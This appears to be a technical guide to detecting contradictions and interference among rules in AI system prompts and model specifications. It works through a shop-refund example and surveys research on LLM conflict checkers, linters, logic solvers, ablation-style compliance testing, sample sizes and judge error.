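Comparing triggers doesn't eliminate any of the 28 pairs, because an upset customer who makes an unclear refund request without a manager's approval could trigger all eight rules. Sorting the rules by what they control helps more. R1, R2 and R3 affect the number of sentences, R4, R5 and R7 affect when the assistant may pay a refund, and R7 and R8 affect questions. That leaves seven pairs within the same group to examine closely, though this sorting could hide a conflict between rules that seem unrelated.

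Two of the seven pairs conflict, R4 with R5 and R5 with R7. The second conflict is easier to overlook. If an upset customer who has bought two kettles wants a refund for "the kettle", R5 requires a refund at once, but R7 requires a question first. Giving R4 precedence over R5 wouldn't settle this, because a manager may have approved the refund without specifying which kettle.

Checking R1, R2 and R3 in pairs finds no contradiction, because a response can follow any two of them by breaking the third. Reading all 56 triples would reveal the conflict among the three, but it is quicker to group the rules that limit the same thing, here the number of sentences, and add up what they require.

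Another way to find conflicts of any size is to describe a situation and try to write one reply that satisfies every rule. Three yes-or-no questions matter most for refunds: whether the customer is upset, whether a manager has approved, and whether the request is clear. They give eight situations. In the four with an upset customer, no reply works:

- Without approval, R4 and R5 conflict, whether or not the request is clear.
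- With approval but an unclear request, R5 and R7 conflict.
- With approval and a clear request, R5 requires a refund, and a reply that grants one can't satisfy R1, R2 and R3 together.

The rules don't formally conflict for a calm customer, but only because none of them requires the assistant to refund her. The assistant could follow all eight rules by never refunding calm customers. The shop presumably expects approved requests to lead to refunds. If it adds that as a rule, R1, R2 and R3 conflict for calm customers too.

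The undefined words are "upset", "unclear", "needless", "friendly", "professional" and "refund reply". "Upset" and "unclear" deserve attention first because they determine when the conflicts arise.

### How well models detect conflicts

Reading a long prompt this way is slow, so you may want a model to do it. He et al. tested 18 models on the simplest version of the task, answering yes or no to whether an instruction contains conflicting constraints. For each of their nine kinds of conflict, they mixed the same 100 consistent instructions with 70 to 100 instructions that contained one conflict of that kind.

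They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged instructions that really contain a conflict) and recall (the share of conflicting instructions that the model flags). If a model catches *c* conflicts, misses *m* and raises *f* false alarms, then:

F1 = 2*c* / (2*c* + *m* + *f*)

Random guessing scores about 50%. These are the average scores for five of the models:

| Model | Conflicts within one type of constraint | Conflicts across two types | All |
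|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.7% | 89.2% | 91.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.7% | 86.3% | 87.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.7% | 74.6% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4o | 88.3% | 78.3% | 84.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.2% | 57.7% | 74.1% |

Many models did worse when the conflict was between two types of constraint, such as a rule about keywords and a required phrase. Two rules about length are easy to match up because they use the same terms, but a ban on a word is harder to match with a required sentence that contains it.

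A model with an F1 score in the high eighties can still raise many false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 88.5% on five of the nine kinds of conflict. If it caught all 100 conflicts of a kind and raised *f* false alarms, then 200 / (200 + *f*) = 0.885, so *f* is about 26. That would mean it wrongly flagged about a quarter of the consistent instructions. He and colleagues don't report this number, but 26 false alarms also fit the model's scores on the other four kinds.

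The same arithmetic suggests that DeepSeek-R1 raised about 8 false alarms and missed about 70 conflicts out of 864, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed only about 12. A developer who plans to review every flag might therefore prefer Claude Sonnet 4.5, despite its lower F1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60.3% on conflicts between keywords and phrases, which suggests that it caught only 47 of 100.

This test is easier than auditing a system prompt in several ways. The chat assistants' prompts that Patsakis and colleagues collected were, on average, about 40 times as long as the instructions in this test. Annotators had revised the planted conflicts until they were indisputable. Each conflict was between two constraints, so the scores don't measure whether models can find conflicts that arise only among three or more. A model also got credit for answering "yes" even if it had identified the wrong pair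 of constraints. However, the newest model in the test dates from September 2025, and current models may well do better.

### Why most flags can be false

A checker that looks at one pair of rules at a time will mostly see pairs that don't conflict. Suppose a prompt has 40 rules, which make 780 pairs, and five of those pairs conflict. Suppose too that the checker catches 90% of real conflicts and wrongly flags 5% of the other pairs. It will then report:

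- 0.90 × 5 = 4.5 real conflicts
- 0.05 × 775 ≈ 39 false ones

Only about one flag in ten is genuine, even though the checker is right about 95% of the pairs. The rates are invented, but the share of genuine flags varies widely in studies of real prompts. In the study by dos Santos and colleagues, reviewers confirmed conflicts in 16 of the 28 rule files that a model flagged. Tafreshipour and colleagues confirmed only 15 of 205 flagged prompt changes.

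Filtering pairs by trigger and subject before running the checker can increase the share of flags that are real conflicts. If 100 pairs remain and all five conflicts are among them, a checker with the same rates would flag 4.5 real conflicts on average and about five false ones, so roughly half its flags would be right. Mason used this kind of filter on Claude Code's prompt.

That estimate is probably too optimistic, because the pairs that a filter discards, such as a rule about tone and a rule about currency, are also the ones a checker is least likely to flag by mistake. If most of the 39 false alarms come from closely related rules, filtering will save money on checks but remove few of the false alarms.

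Human review is still worthwhile when only one flag in ten is genuine, because reading the 43 flagged pairs is far less work than reading all 780. The review goes faster if the checker must give an example with each flag, describing an input for which no reply would satisfy both rules. A reviewer can judge an example such as "an upset customer without a manager's approval" in seconds. If the example has an acceptable reply, the flag is probably false.

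### OpenAI's contradiction checker

OpenAI's *Optimize Prompts* includes the full instructions for a contradiction checker that runs on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. The instructions define a contradiction as "two clauses that cannot both be followed" and exclude overlaps. The model must compare every command or prohibition with all the others and list at most five contradictions. Separate checkers look for unclear output formats and for sample replies that break the prompt's rules.

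The definition covers only two clauses at a time, so it excludes conflicts that arise only when three or more clauses are combined. The limit of five keeps the list short, but a long prompt could contain more contradictions, so a developer should run the checker again after fixing the first batch.

In OpenAI's demonstration, a prompt for extracting product details requires an error message if any required field is missing, but a note at the end allows "null" instead. The checker flags this as a contradiction. A reply with the error message follows both instructions, because the note only permits "null". The flag is still useful, because the prompt leaves it unclear which output the developer wants.

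OpenAI reports that its checkers gave the right answer on all 20 hand-labelled examples. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI had also used them to adjust the instructions and choose the model. Even a perfect score on 20 new examples would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Only some of the examples concerned contradictions, and the only one of these that OpenAI prints is an easy case, in which an instruction in English to always answer in English is followed by one in Spanish never to do so.

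The next step in OpenAI's system, in which another model rewrites the prompt, is riskier than the check itself. The model keeps whichever clause "preserves the message intent" and removes or merges the other. In the example about English, OpenAI's expected answer keeps the first rule, even though the user writes in Spanish. A company with Spanish-speaking customers might have wanted to keep the second. OpenAI's optimiser for GPT-5 has the same problem, since no tool can work out from two contradictory sentences which one the developer would give up. Developers can avoid this by running only the checker and deciding on each repair themselves.

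### Linters and controlled languages

Programmers use linters to check source code for suspicious patterns without running it. PromptLint, the checker that flagged vague quantifiers in most of the 407 collected prompts, does the same for prompts. A linter based on fixed patterns takes little compute and gives the same result every time. It works well for faults visible in the form of the text, such as a missing field or a duplicated paragraph, but it can't tell whether two differently worded rules conflict.

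Even simple faults can be hard to confirm from a single file. *λ_A* (2026) describes a linter for AI agents' configuration files, which its developers ran on 835 files from public projects. They checked 50 of the reported errors by hand, and 27 were genuine. Only 11 of 28 reports of an empty system prompt were correct, because many projects keep the prompt in their program code. A linter that checks one file at a time can also miss contradictions between rules in different files.

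A more ambitious approach is to restrict how people write prompts so that programs can check more of the content. *When Prompt Engineering Meets Software Engineering* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a controlled language called CNL-P, in which prompts have labelled parts for the assistant's role, its constraints, the types of data it handles, its variables and the steps of its work. Its linter splits a prompt into these parts, then checks details such as whether each variable has the right type.

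To test the linter, Xing and colleagues had GPT-4o generate 47 faulty prompts from three handwritten templates. In one, a workout planner receives the region "JP" but accepts only five other regions. The linter found all 47 faults, while GPT-4o correctly located and explained 36 (76.6%). The test was small, and the researchers chose the kinds of fault to suit CNL-P, so the perfect score doesn't show how the linter would perform on faults in real prompts.

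It also wouldn't find the shop's contradictions. CNL-P leaves the text of each constraint in ordinary language, so "never refund without a manager's approval" and "if the customer is upset, refund at once" would both pass as valid constraints. Xing and colleagues list a tool for detecting inconsistent requirements as future work. *Agents as Software* (2026), a research agenda, suggests that static checkers could flag contradictory sections and incomplete rules about when to pass a problem to a human.

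CNL-P may also be harder for some prompt authors to use. Evaluators without technical training found its structure clear but took longer to understand its types and variables, and rated it lower for readability. The people who know a shop's refund policy best may also lack technical training.

### Checking each new instruction as someone writes it

Conflicts are easier to find if the prompt is checked each time someone changes it. Adding one rule to a prompt with 40 rules creates only 40 new pairs to check, which would produce about two false flags at the false-alarm rate assumed above. The person who added the rule also still remembers why they added it.

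In *IntentLint*, Feng, Zhao and Crisan (2026) built a tool like this for teams that analyse data with an AI assistant. The team keeps a shared list of rules, such as one requiring each request to name the data it refers to. Each rule has an author, a description, a trigger and a severity level (information, warning or error). When someone types a request to the assistant, a language model compares it with the rules, points out possible conflicts and suggests a better wording before the assistant writes any code.

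Two people reviewed 860 pairs of requests and rules from the tool's logs and judged whether the rule should have applied in each. Their agreement with each other was 0.92, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. The model's agreement with them averaged 0.86 but ranged from 0.64 to 0.91 depending on the rule. Some false alarms occurred because the tool checked too coarsely. For example, it reported a conflict when two people used the same variable name in parts of the analysis that never interacted.

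In a study with 16 analysts, participants edited their requests 75 times with IntentLint and 40 times with an ordinary coding assistant. They also rated IntentLint much more helpful for catching conflicts early. Feng and colleagues didn't measure whether the analyses improved. Each participant worked alone for about 20 minutes per tool, on a notebook the researchers had prepared.

IntentLint checks requests against a shared list of rules, but doesn't check the rules against each other. The rules could start to contradict each other as a team adds to the list, and the researchers acknowledge that a short study couldn't show how rules go stale or conflict over time. A prompt author could adapt the idea by checking each proposed rule against the existing prompt.

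### Translating rules into logic

A satisfiability solver is a program that takes a set of logical formulas and either finds values that make them all true or proves that none exist. Many solvers can also handle numbers. When the formulas conflict, the solver can return an "unsat core", a subset of them that cannot all be true together. The subset can be any size, so a solver can find conflicts among three or more formulas that checking pairs would miss.

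*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (Hall and Eiers, 2026) applied this method to 64 safety requirements for a hemodialysis machine, which filters a patient's blood. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated the requirements into formulas with 85 variables, such as whether the alarm is active, and the solver Z3 checked them. Z3 found two redundant requirements and no contradictions, so the test shows that the method can process a realistic document, but not how many real contradictions it would catch.

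In another experiment, Hall and Eiers replaced one requirement at a time with a faulty version. For example, one requirement calls for disconnection and an alarm if the dialysis fluid falls below 33 °C, and the faulty version requires the opposite. All 64 altered documents still passed the consistency check. The researchers detected 63 of the faults, but only by comparing each altered requirement with the original, which isn't possible for a prompt that was wrong from the start.

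A consistency check can even pass two conditional rules that directly oppose each other. Let *u* mean that the customer is upset, *a* that a manager has approved, and *g* that the assistant grants a refund. The shop's conflicting rules become:

- R4: if not *a*, then not *g*
- R5: if *u*, then *g*

A solver can satisfy both by making *u* false, since R5 doesn't apply to a calm customer, so it reports the rules as consistent. But the shop can't control whether a customer is calm. If the auditor fixes *u* as true and *a* as false, R5 requires *g* and R4 forbids it, and the solver reports the conflict.

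A basic consistency check tests whether at least one input has an output that satisfies every rule, but a prompt author needs to know whether every input has such an output. *FCP* (Shashank, 2026), a method for checking AI-written programs and other output against the original request, addresses the second question. It defines a conflict as a sequence of inputs for which every possible output breaks a rule. For a single input, this means the common set *F(x)* is empty.

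Shashank's main example is an online checkout with seven rules. One makes shipping free for carts worth $50 or more, and another says that adding items must never lower the total. A $49.99 cart costs $54.98 with shipping, but a $50.00 cart costs $50.00, so adding one cent of goods lowers the total by almost $5. Each total looks fine on its own, and the conflict appears only when someone compares the two. Across ten programming tasks with planted conflicts, FCP found nine of the conflicts before any code was written.

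To separate the two questions, an auditor has to label what the assistant controls and what it doesn't. Shashank first tried a simpler test, which flagged any trigger that could never occur if every requirement held. On a consistent set of requirements for a hardware component, it reported dozens of false conflicts. One of the redundant requirements in the hemodialysis document shows how this can happen. Under it, the machine must stop the blood pump and sound an alarm if a pressure reading falls below its limit. Another requirement is that the pressure always stay well above that limit, so logically the alarm will never be needed. Hall and Eiers treat such a result as a reason for an engineer to look more closely, and deleting the alarm would be a mistake. *MANTRA* (2026), which uses Z3 to validate compliance tests for AI agents, reports a related difficulty. The most obvious query was too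 coarse because the solver could satisfy it in ways unrelated to the real disagreement.

### Errors in the translation

The solver's answer is reliable only if the formulas are accurate. If a model translates "refund reply" as a reply that grants a refund, the solver will exclude replies that refuse one. Both studies check for such problems by translating each requirement more than once and comparing the results. Hall and Eiers had the model translate each requirement five times, and for 12 of the 64 requirements, the translations weren't all equivalent. In one case, the document gave one threshold for flow rates of "0 to 200" and another for "200 to 400", leaving it unclear which applied at exactly 200. The solver can give 200 as an example, making it easy for a person to decide which threshold should apply.

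Matching translations can still be wrong, because models may share an assumption. In one of Shashank's tasks, both translations and all three models that wrote the code interpreted an ambiguous phrase the same way, so FCP approved three faulty programs. Shashank found at least one such failure for every kind of agreement in the study. Hall and Eiers also acknowledge that they don't directly measure whether a translation matches what the author meant.

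Rules about tone are harder to translate, since no formula captures "friendly but professional". *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2026) proposes a solver that accepts both logical constraints and constraints in ordinary language, which a language model interprets. The solver can handle R1 and R6 together, but its answer about R6 still depends on the model's judgement. FCP instead labels each sentence or line of a text and checks the order of the labels. In an early version, the solver produced an email that satisfied the rules but had its sales points hidden inside the closing lines. Shashank had to add a rule to exclude this, which a human writer would not need.

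For the shop, a solver is most useful for R4, R5 and R7, which depend on facts a program can represent, such as whether a manager has approved. Spending a few hours translating rules for the solver would be reasonable when a mistake would make the shop pay out money. For R6, having two managers judge a handful of sample replies would reveal more than a solver.

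## How can conflicts be found by running the model?

A developer can find conflicts by measuring how often the model follows one rule with and without a second rule in the prompt. If compliance falls when the second rule is present, it interferes with the first, even if the two don't look contradictory. A large effect shows up in a few hundred replies, but a small one can take thousands. An unreliable validator can hide an effect or create a false one.

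### Why reading the prompt isn't enough

Some contradictions between rules don't change what the model does. Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, gave Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 small programming tasks with a set of written rules, then tried 12 rules designed to oppose the originals. Ten had no effect. The opposing rules changed the outcome in 3 of 51 combinations of task and model, and in none of 19 where the original rule went against the model's default.

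Other rules look compatible but still interfere with each other. One of Mitsui's rules required a function to preserve the type of number it received, so a function for octagonal numbers should turn 3.5 into 29.75. Another required the function to raise an error for invalid input, including "type violations". With all 12 rules in the prompt, both models wrote functions that rejected 3.5, apparently because they counted any number with a decimal part as a type violation. Mitsui also asked each model five times which existing rules conflicted with the rule about preserving types, and neither named the rule about invalid input. This is one conflict, so it doesn't show how often reading the rules misses a conflict.

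Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, found a simpler case. The two instructions were to write exactly five bullet points and to include a section headed "Assumptions" with at least two items. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always followed either instruction alone but never managed both together. It probably failed because it listed the assumptions as extra bullets, although three ordinary bullets and two assumptions would have satisfied both instructions.

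### The test in five steps

1. *Write a validator for each rule.* For R4, a script can report a violation whenever the assistant pays a refund and the order record shows no approval.
2. *Write inputs that trigger one rule, the other, and both.* A calm customer without approval triggers R4, an upset customer with approval triggers R5, and an upset customer without approval triggers both.
3. *Make a second version of the prompt* that has neutral text of equal length in place of one rule.
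4. *Sample many replies* with each version, because a single reply can't distinguish a compliance rate of 95% from one of 80%.
5. *Compare the compliance rates* separately for each kind of input.

Let *Cᵢ* be the compliance rate of rule *i* on the chosen inputs. The interference of rule *j* with rule *i* is:

*I(j → i)* = *Cᵢ*(neutral text in place of *j*) − *Cᵢ*(*j* present)

A positive value means that rule *j* makes the model follow rule *i* less often. The value can also be negative, which means that rule *j* helps. For example, Anand and Chattaraj found that requiring a section often helped models follow an instruction to name sources, perhaps because the section was a natural place to list them.

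Interference can be much stronger in one direction than in the other. If the model nearly always follows R4, then R5 barely interferes with R4, but R4 interferes heavily with R5. A developer who measured only how often the model follows R4 would miss the conflict.

To test every pair of rules, the shop needs only the full prompt and eight other versions, each with one rule replaced. These nine versions give all 56 interference values if all eight validators check every reply and the inputs trigger the rules in the right combinations. Because the other rules stay in the prompt, this design can also reveal the joint conflict among R1, R2 and R3. For example, replacing the three-sentence limit should make the model include the four warnings more often.

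Some researchers estimate interference from a single set of replies instead. *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) defines one constraint as interfering with another if replies that satisfy the first are less likely than average to satisfy the second. This method takes less computation, but a third factor can distort the result. For example, a long, rambling complaint might lead the model to break both R1 and R6, so the two failures would occur together even if neither rule affected the other. Vasileva measured how often 601 pairs of constraints failed together, comparing only prompts with the same number of constraints because almost all constraints fail when a prompt contains many.

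### Neutral text and other controls

Deleting R5 would remove the conflict, but it would also shorten the prompt and move later rules up, and either change could affect compliance. In Anand and Chattaraj's prompts with 20 instructions, adding padding lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's compliance from 63% to 49%, and sorting the instructions by category lowered it to 50%. GPT-5-mini's compliance barely changed in either case. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026), a longer wording of the same instruction lowered compliance by 6.7 percentage points across nine models, and moving its target later in the sentence lowered it by 18.2 points.

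*On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) reports that lengthening an instruction without adding constraints had a negligible effect on how well models did the task. But neutral text takes almost no effort to add, so there is little reason to leave it out.

R5, "If the customer is upset, refund at once", can be replaced with "The shop has two floors and a lift", which is also eight words long but contains no instruction. If the model follows R4 more often after the replacement, prompt length can't be the reason.

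The replacement leaves the prompt with one fewer rule, so overload could still explain a small difference. To check, the shop can replace R5 with an unrelated rule, such as "Always write the shop's name in capital letters." If compliance with R4 stays high with that rule in place, the problem comes from R5's content.

Another check is to reverse the order of the two rules. Laddha and colleagues found that models usually follow the first of two conflicting lines in a message, so a test in one order could make R5 look harmless just because R4 comes first. They sent each pair in both orders and tested each instruction alone to confirm that the model could follow it.

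When several rules might be responsible for a failure, the developer can remove them one at a time. Mitsui did this for the octagonal number function. Removing the rule about invalid input restored the correct answer on both models, while removing any of ten other rules did not. In a similar case, three replies per condition were too few to identify the cause, because removing either of two rules seemed to fix the problem. With nine replies, removing the rule about invalid input worked every time, but removing the other rule worked only four times.

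Removing rules one at a time can miss the cause of a behaviour if the prompt states the same rule twice. If the shop's prompt contained two sentences telling the assistant to refund upset customers, deleting only one might not change what the assistant does. Duplicates are common enough for this to matter, since Mason found 13 overlaps in Claude Code's prompt.

The developer should also check that the test itself works. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a way to detect changes in a model's behaviour, and includes one comparison with no true difference and others with a known difference. The shop could likewise compare two neutral sentences, which should give an interference near zero. It could then plant an obvious contradiction of R4, such as "Refund every customer at once." If the planted rule appears harmless, the shop should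 check that the validator works and that the model follows the planted rule when given it alone.

### Calm and upset customers

Suppose the shop writes 100 messages from calm customers and 100 from upset ones. All of them ask for a refund that no manager has approved. The assistant answers each message once with each version of the prompt, and the script for R4 checks the replies. The figures here are invented:

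| Customers | R4 followed, neutral text in place of R5 | R4 followed, R5 present | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 96 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 1 point |
| Upset | 95 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 15 points |

The standard error measures how much a difference would vary by chance if the shop repeated the test. For upset customers, treating the two sets of replies as independent, it is:

√(0.95 × 0.05/100 + 0.80 × 0.20/100) ≈ 0.046, or 4.6 points

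The 95% confidence interval is roughly 6 to 24 points, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. For calm customers, the difference is 1 point with a standard error of 2.9, which is consistent with no interference. A conditional conflict should produce this pattern.

Mixing the two groups would have hidden the interference. If one customer in ten is upset, the average interference is only 2.4 points, and a test with 100 typical messages would probably miss it.

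None of these upset customers has approval, so if the model follows R4 in 80% of replies, it follows R5 in at most 20% of those same replies. If the model would refund 90% of upset customers with neutral text in place of R4, then R4's interference with R5 is at least 70 points.

### How many replies are enough?

The number of replies needed depends mainly on the size of the effect. Let *p₁* and *p₂* be the two compliance rates and *δ* the difference between them. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each version of the prompt needs about this many independent replies:

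*n* = 7.85 × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / *δ²*

| Fall in compliance | Replies per version |
|---|---|
| 95% to 80% | about 70 |
| 95% to 90% | about 430 |
| 95% to 93% | about 2,200 |

Testing both versions on the same messages reduces these numbers, because a difficult message is then equally difficult for both. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for this paired design. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), pairing the questions and averaging several answers to each can reveal differences several times smaller than could otherwise be detected.

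The shop learns less from ten replies to one message than from one reply to each of ten messages. Suppose the 100 replies came from ten messages with ten replies each, and half of the variation in compliance came from differences between messages. In an unpaired comparison, the variance would grow by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5. The standard error would rise from 4.6 to 10.7 points, and a difference of 15 points could easily be due to chance. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing test results, notes that accounting for repeated samples can make standard errors more than three times as large as the usual ones.

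Treating replies to the same prompt as independent can change a study's conclusion. Anand and Chattaraj tested whether a rewritten prompt made Claude Sonnet 4.6 follow fewer instructions. They compared 1,200 pairs of replies, many of which shared a prompt. When they treated the pairs as independent, the apparent harm was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but it was not significant once the analysis accounted for the shared prompts (p = 0.49).

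Repeated replies can still show whether the assistant treats identical messages differently. A nearly even split can also mean a rule's boundary is unclear. In Mitsui's tests, the models sometimes split three to two on whether an input counted as "invalid".

### Testing many pairs at once

Testing more pairs produces more false alarms. Each test yields a p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no interference. If none of the shop's rules interfered with each other, 56 tests at the 5% level would still produce about three false alarms.

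The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps the share of flags that are false to no more than about 5% on average. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank *k* at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × *k*/*m*, and flags the *k* results up to that rank. Laddha and colleagues applied it to 2,103 tests.

The invented result for upset customers has a p-value of about 0.001. If it were the only notable result among 56 tests, the limit would be 0.0009, which it would narrowly miss. If the shop tested only the seven pairs that looked suspicious in the static audit, there would be 14 tests and a limit of 0.0036, which the result would easily meet. The shop could test those seven pairs first and treat anything it finds in the other pairs as a lead to confirm with new messages.

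Anand and Chattaraj tested all 231 pairs of 22 instructions, such as "at most 50 words" and "output valid JSON" (a strict data format). For each pair, they measured how often a model followed both instructions and compared this with the product of the rates for each instruction alone. The two figures should match if the instructions don't affect each other. Fifteen pairs were logically impossible to follow together, nine of them because JSON doesn't allow headings or bullets.

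Of the other 216 pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did significantly worse than expected on 26, GPT-5-mini on 23 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 34. The paper summarises this as about 12%, but its confidence interval of 4.6% to 11.6% doesn't include that figure. Anand and Chattaraj caution that the count depends on the significance rule. We can be more certain that such pairs exist than about how many there are. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026), for instance, asking for both a set number of words and a set number of bullets consistently lowered joint compliance on three models, by 15% to 22% on average.

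Testing instructions in pairs doesn't predict how well a model will follow a long prompt. GPT-5-mini had the fewest conflicting pairs, but its compliance fell the most as instructions accumulated, from 96% with one instruction to 20% with twenty.

In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) propose a conflict score that a developer can recalculate after each new rule. They gave a model each pair of a prompt's instructions separately, counted the replies that broke at least one of the two, and divided the total by the number of instructions in the prompt. For Llama-3.3-70B, the average score rose from 0.24 with two instructions to 2.03 with ten. They infer that conflicts partly explain why compliance falls in longer prompts.

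Most of that rise comes from the larger number of pairs. With ten instructions, each is paired with nine others instead of one, and 2.03 divided by nine is 0.23, so the average pair was no worse in the longer prompts. The score also doesn't subtract the failures that each instruction causes alone, so one difficult instruction can appear to conflict with all the others.

### Generating the tests automatically

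Models can write many of the test inputs. *PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that uses a model to list a prompt's output rules and write the opposite of each. The tool then generates inputs for both the rules and their opposites, and a judging model checks the replies. For one prompt, the output must be a word's part of speech and nothing else, so the opposite rule requires an explanation too. From that opposite rule, the tool generated the test word "play", which can be a noun or a verb and so may lead a model to add an explanation.

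In tests on 22 prompts and four open-weight models, these inputs caused more violations on average than inputs generated by a model without the list of rules. Inputs based on the opposite rules caused the most. The tool may not have found more faults, however, since many inputs can expose the same one. A judging model rated 89% of the listed rules as present in the prompts. Some of the rest covered cases the prompts didn't address, such as what a news classifier should do with an article that fits two categories, so an invented rule can reveal a gap in the prompt.

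PromptPex would need changes to find the shop's conflicts. It tests rules one at a time, and its judge doesn't receive the input. The judge therefore can't check whether a refund followed R4 or R5, because that depends on whether the customer was upset or a manager had approved. Sharma and colleagues also ran each test only once per model.

A better way to find conflicts is to test with messages that trigger two rules at once. *EDGEGEN* (2026), a method for testing agents on unusual cases, uses a model to extract rules in the form "WHEN X situation, agent MUST/MUST NOT do Y". With R4 and R5 in that form, the shop can ask for messages that meet both conditions, such as one from a furious customer whose refund no manager has approved.

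Generated tests can still miss the point in question. Mitsui had three models write 600 sets of tests for programming tasks that each had one undecided question, such as whether counting starts at zero or one. In 42.7% of the sets, no test distinguished between the two answers. To fix this, Mitsui proposes writing two throwaway programs that differ only on that question and keeping an input only if their outputs differ. This produced a suitable input for 92.5% of the questions. The shop could similarly run the same messages with two prompts, one without R4 and one without R5, and keep the messages on which the assistant acts differently.

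*Metamorphic testing* checks a relation between several outputs, so it doesn't need a correct answer. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that this suits language models because many of their tasks have no single right answer. The shop might require that making a message angrier never changes whether the assistant refunds without approval. A violation would expose the conflict even if nobody had noticed R5.

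*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) collected 191 such relations and put 36 of them into a tool, LLMorph, which ran 561,297 groups of tests on three models. False alarms were a major problem, partly because language is ambiguous. For example, a rewrite meant to change only the customer's tone might also change what she is asking for. The tool's built-in tasks, such as answering questions about a passage, don't include checking a system prompt. However, *LLMORPH* (2026) explains that users can add their own tasks and that the inputs need no labels. The shop could therefore start with old customer messages.

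### Running the tests again after a change

A regression test is one that a developer repeats after a change to check that nothing has got worse. For prompts, the change may be an update by the model's maker. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (2023) describes an update from one OpenAI model to another that made a prompt much worse at classifying toxic comments. The update also changed which of two prompts worked better, so the paper recommends recording the versions of both the prompt and the model. *RETAIN* (2024) presents a tool for such updates that looks for groups of inputs on which the old and new models behave differently.

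*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes automatically running a fixed set of important cases and past failures after any change to the model, the prompt template or the documents the model draws on. These tests are meant to catch broken constraints, so the wording of replies can vary. Yang and colleagues recommend also checking requirements that the prompt leaves out, since a new model may not meet them without being told, even if the old one did.

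The shop's fixed set should include messages that trigger R4 and R5 together, even after the shop repairs the conflict. The shop should also compare rates over many replies. With 100 replies per version, the test would detect a fall from 95% to 80% about nine times in ten, but a fall from 95% to 90% only about one time in four.

Mitsui planned to test whether rerunning old cases after each new rule catches more conflicts than asking a model to compare the rules. The experiment produced too few conflicts to tell.

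### When the validator is wrong

A validator makes two kinds of mistake. Its *sensitivity* is the share of compliant replies that it passes, and its *specificity* is the share of violations that it catches. As *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains, the pass rate from an imperfect judging model is generally biased. If the true compliance rate is *θ*, the sensitivity *q₁* and the specificity *q₀*, the expected pass rate is:

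*p* = *q₁θ* + (1 − *q₀*)(1 − *θ*)

When the validator is equally accurate for both versions of the prompt, the measured interference is the true interference multiplied by *q₁* + *q₀* − 1. With a sensitivity (*q₁*) of 95% and a specificity (*q₀*) of 85%, a true difference of 15 points is measured as 12 points.

A poor judge greatly increases the number of replies needed. The judging model that Elder and colleagues used was right 73% of the time. If its sensitivity and specificity were both 73%, the 15-point difference would shrink to about 7 points, and the shop would need around 720 replies per version instead of 70.

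Developers can estimate *q₁* and *q₀* by having people label some of the replies, then solve the equation for *θ*. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that figures corrected this way can become unstable when people have labelled only a few replies, and that no correction fully fixes a comparison made by a poor judge.

The judge's error rates may also differ between the two versions. With R5 in the prompt, the assistant might write "I'll sort this out for you right away" more often without paying anything. A judge that counted this as a refund would report interference that doesn't exist. A script that checks the payment record avoids the problem, so R4 doesn't need a judging model.

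Scripts can also give wrong verdicts. In a pilot study, Anand and Chattaraj reviewed their scripts and reversed 8% of the verdicts. A later check found a script that had accepted a formatting marker as a short title. Mitsui compared two automatic checks on 703 programs and found 24 disagreements. Both checks were wrong in four of those cases, partly because one treated an accidental crash as a deliberate error message.

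Yang and colleagues suggest that inconsistent verdicts from validators, especially ones that differ from human judgments, may also mean that the requirement itself is ambiguous or doesn't match what the developer wants. If two judging models disagree about whether a casual reply follows R6, the shop can show the reply to several managers. If the managers agree with each other, at least one of the judging models needs better instructions. If the managers disagree too, a better judging model won't help, and the shop has to decide what "friendly but professional" means.

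## How can a style guide or a model specification be tested for conflicts?

A tester can write requests in which two principles favour different answers, collect responses from several models, and check the guide or specification wherever the responses differ most. This finds real faults, but models also disagree for reasons unrelated to the text. To find vague rules, the tester can have several readers judge the same outputs against the rules and measure how often they agree.

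### How these documents differ from a short prompt

Model specifications, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's Constitution, set standards for a company's models, as a style guide does for an organisation's writing. Both contain fewer commands like R4 and more principles, such as "be helpful" or "use plain language". *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) borrows the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between rules, which either apply or don't, and principles, which people have to weigh against each other. Most clashes between principles are therefore tensions, and the document needs to give enough guidance to settle them.

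These instructions usually clash only in some situations. For example, "Use plain language" and "use the correct legal term" are compatible in a notice about opening hours, but not in a letter about an injunction.

OpenAI acknowledges in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that its objectives can conflict, and it has the model follow a chain of command. Each section of the Model Spec has one of five levels of authority, and the higher level takes precedence, so a tester can concentrate on conflicts within a level. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the opening statement of OpenAI's goals is not a direct instruction to the model, so the model may not have to resolve a conflict between one of those goals and a rule.

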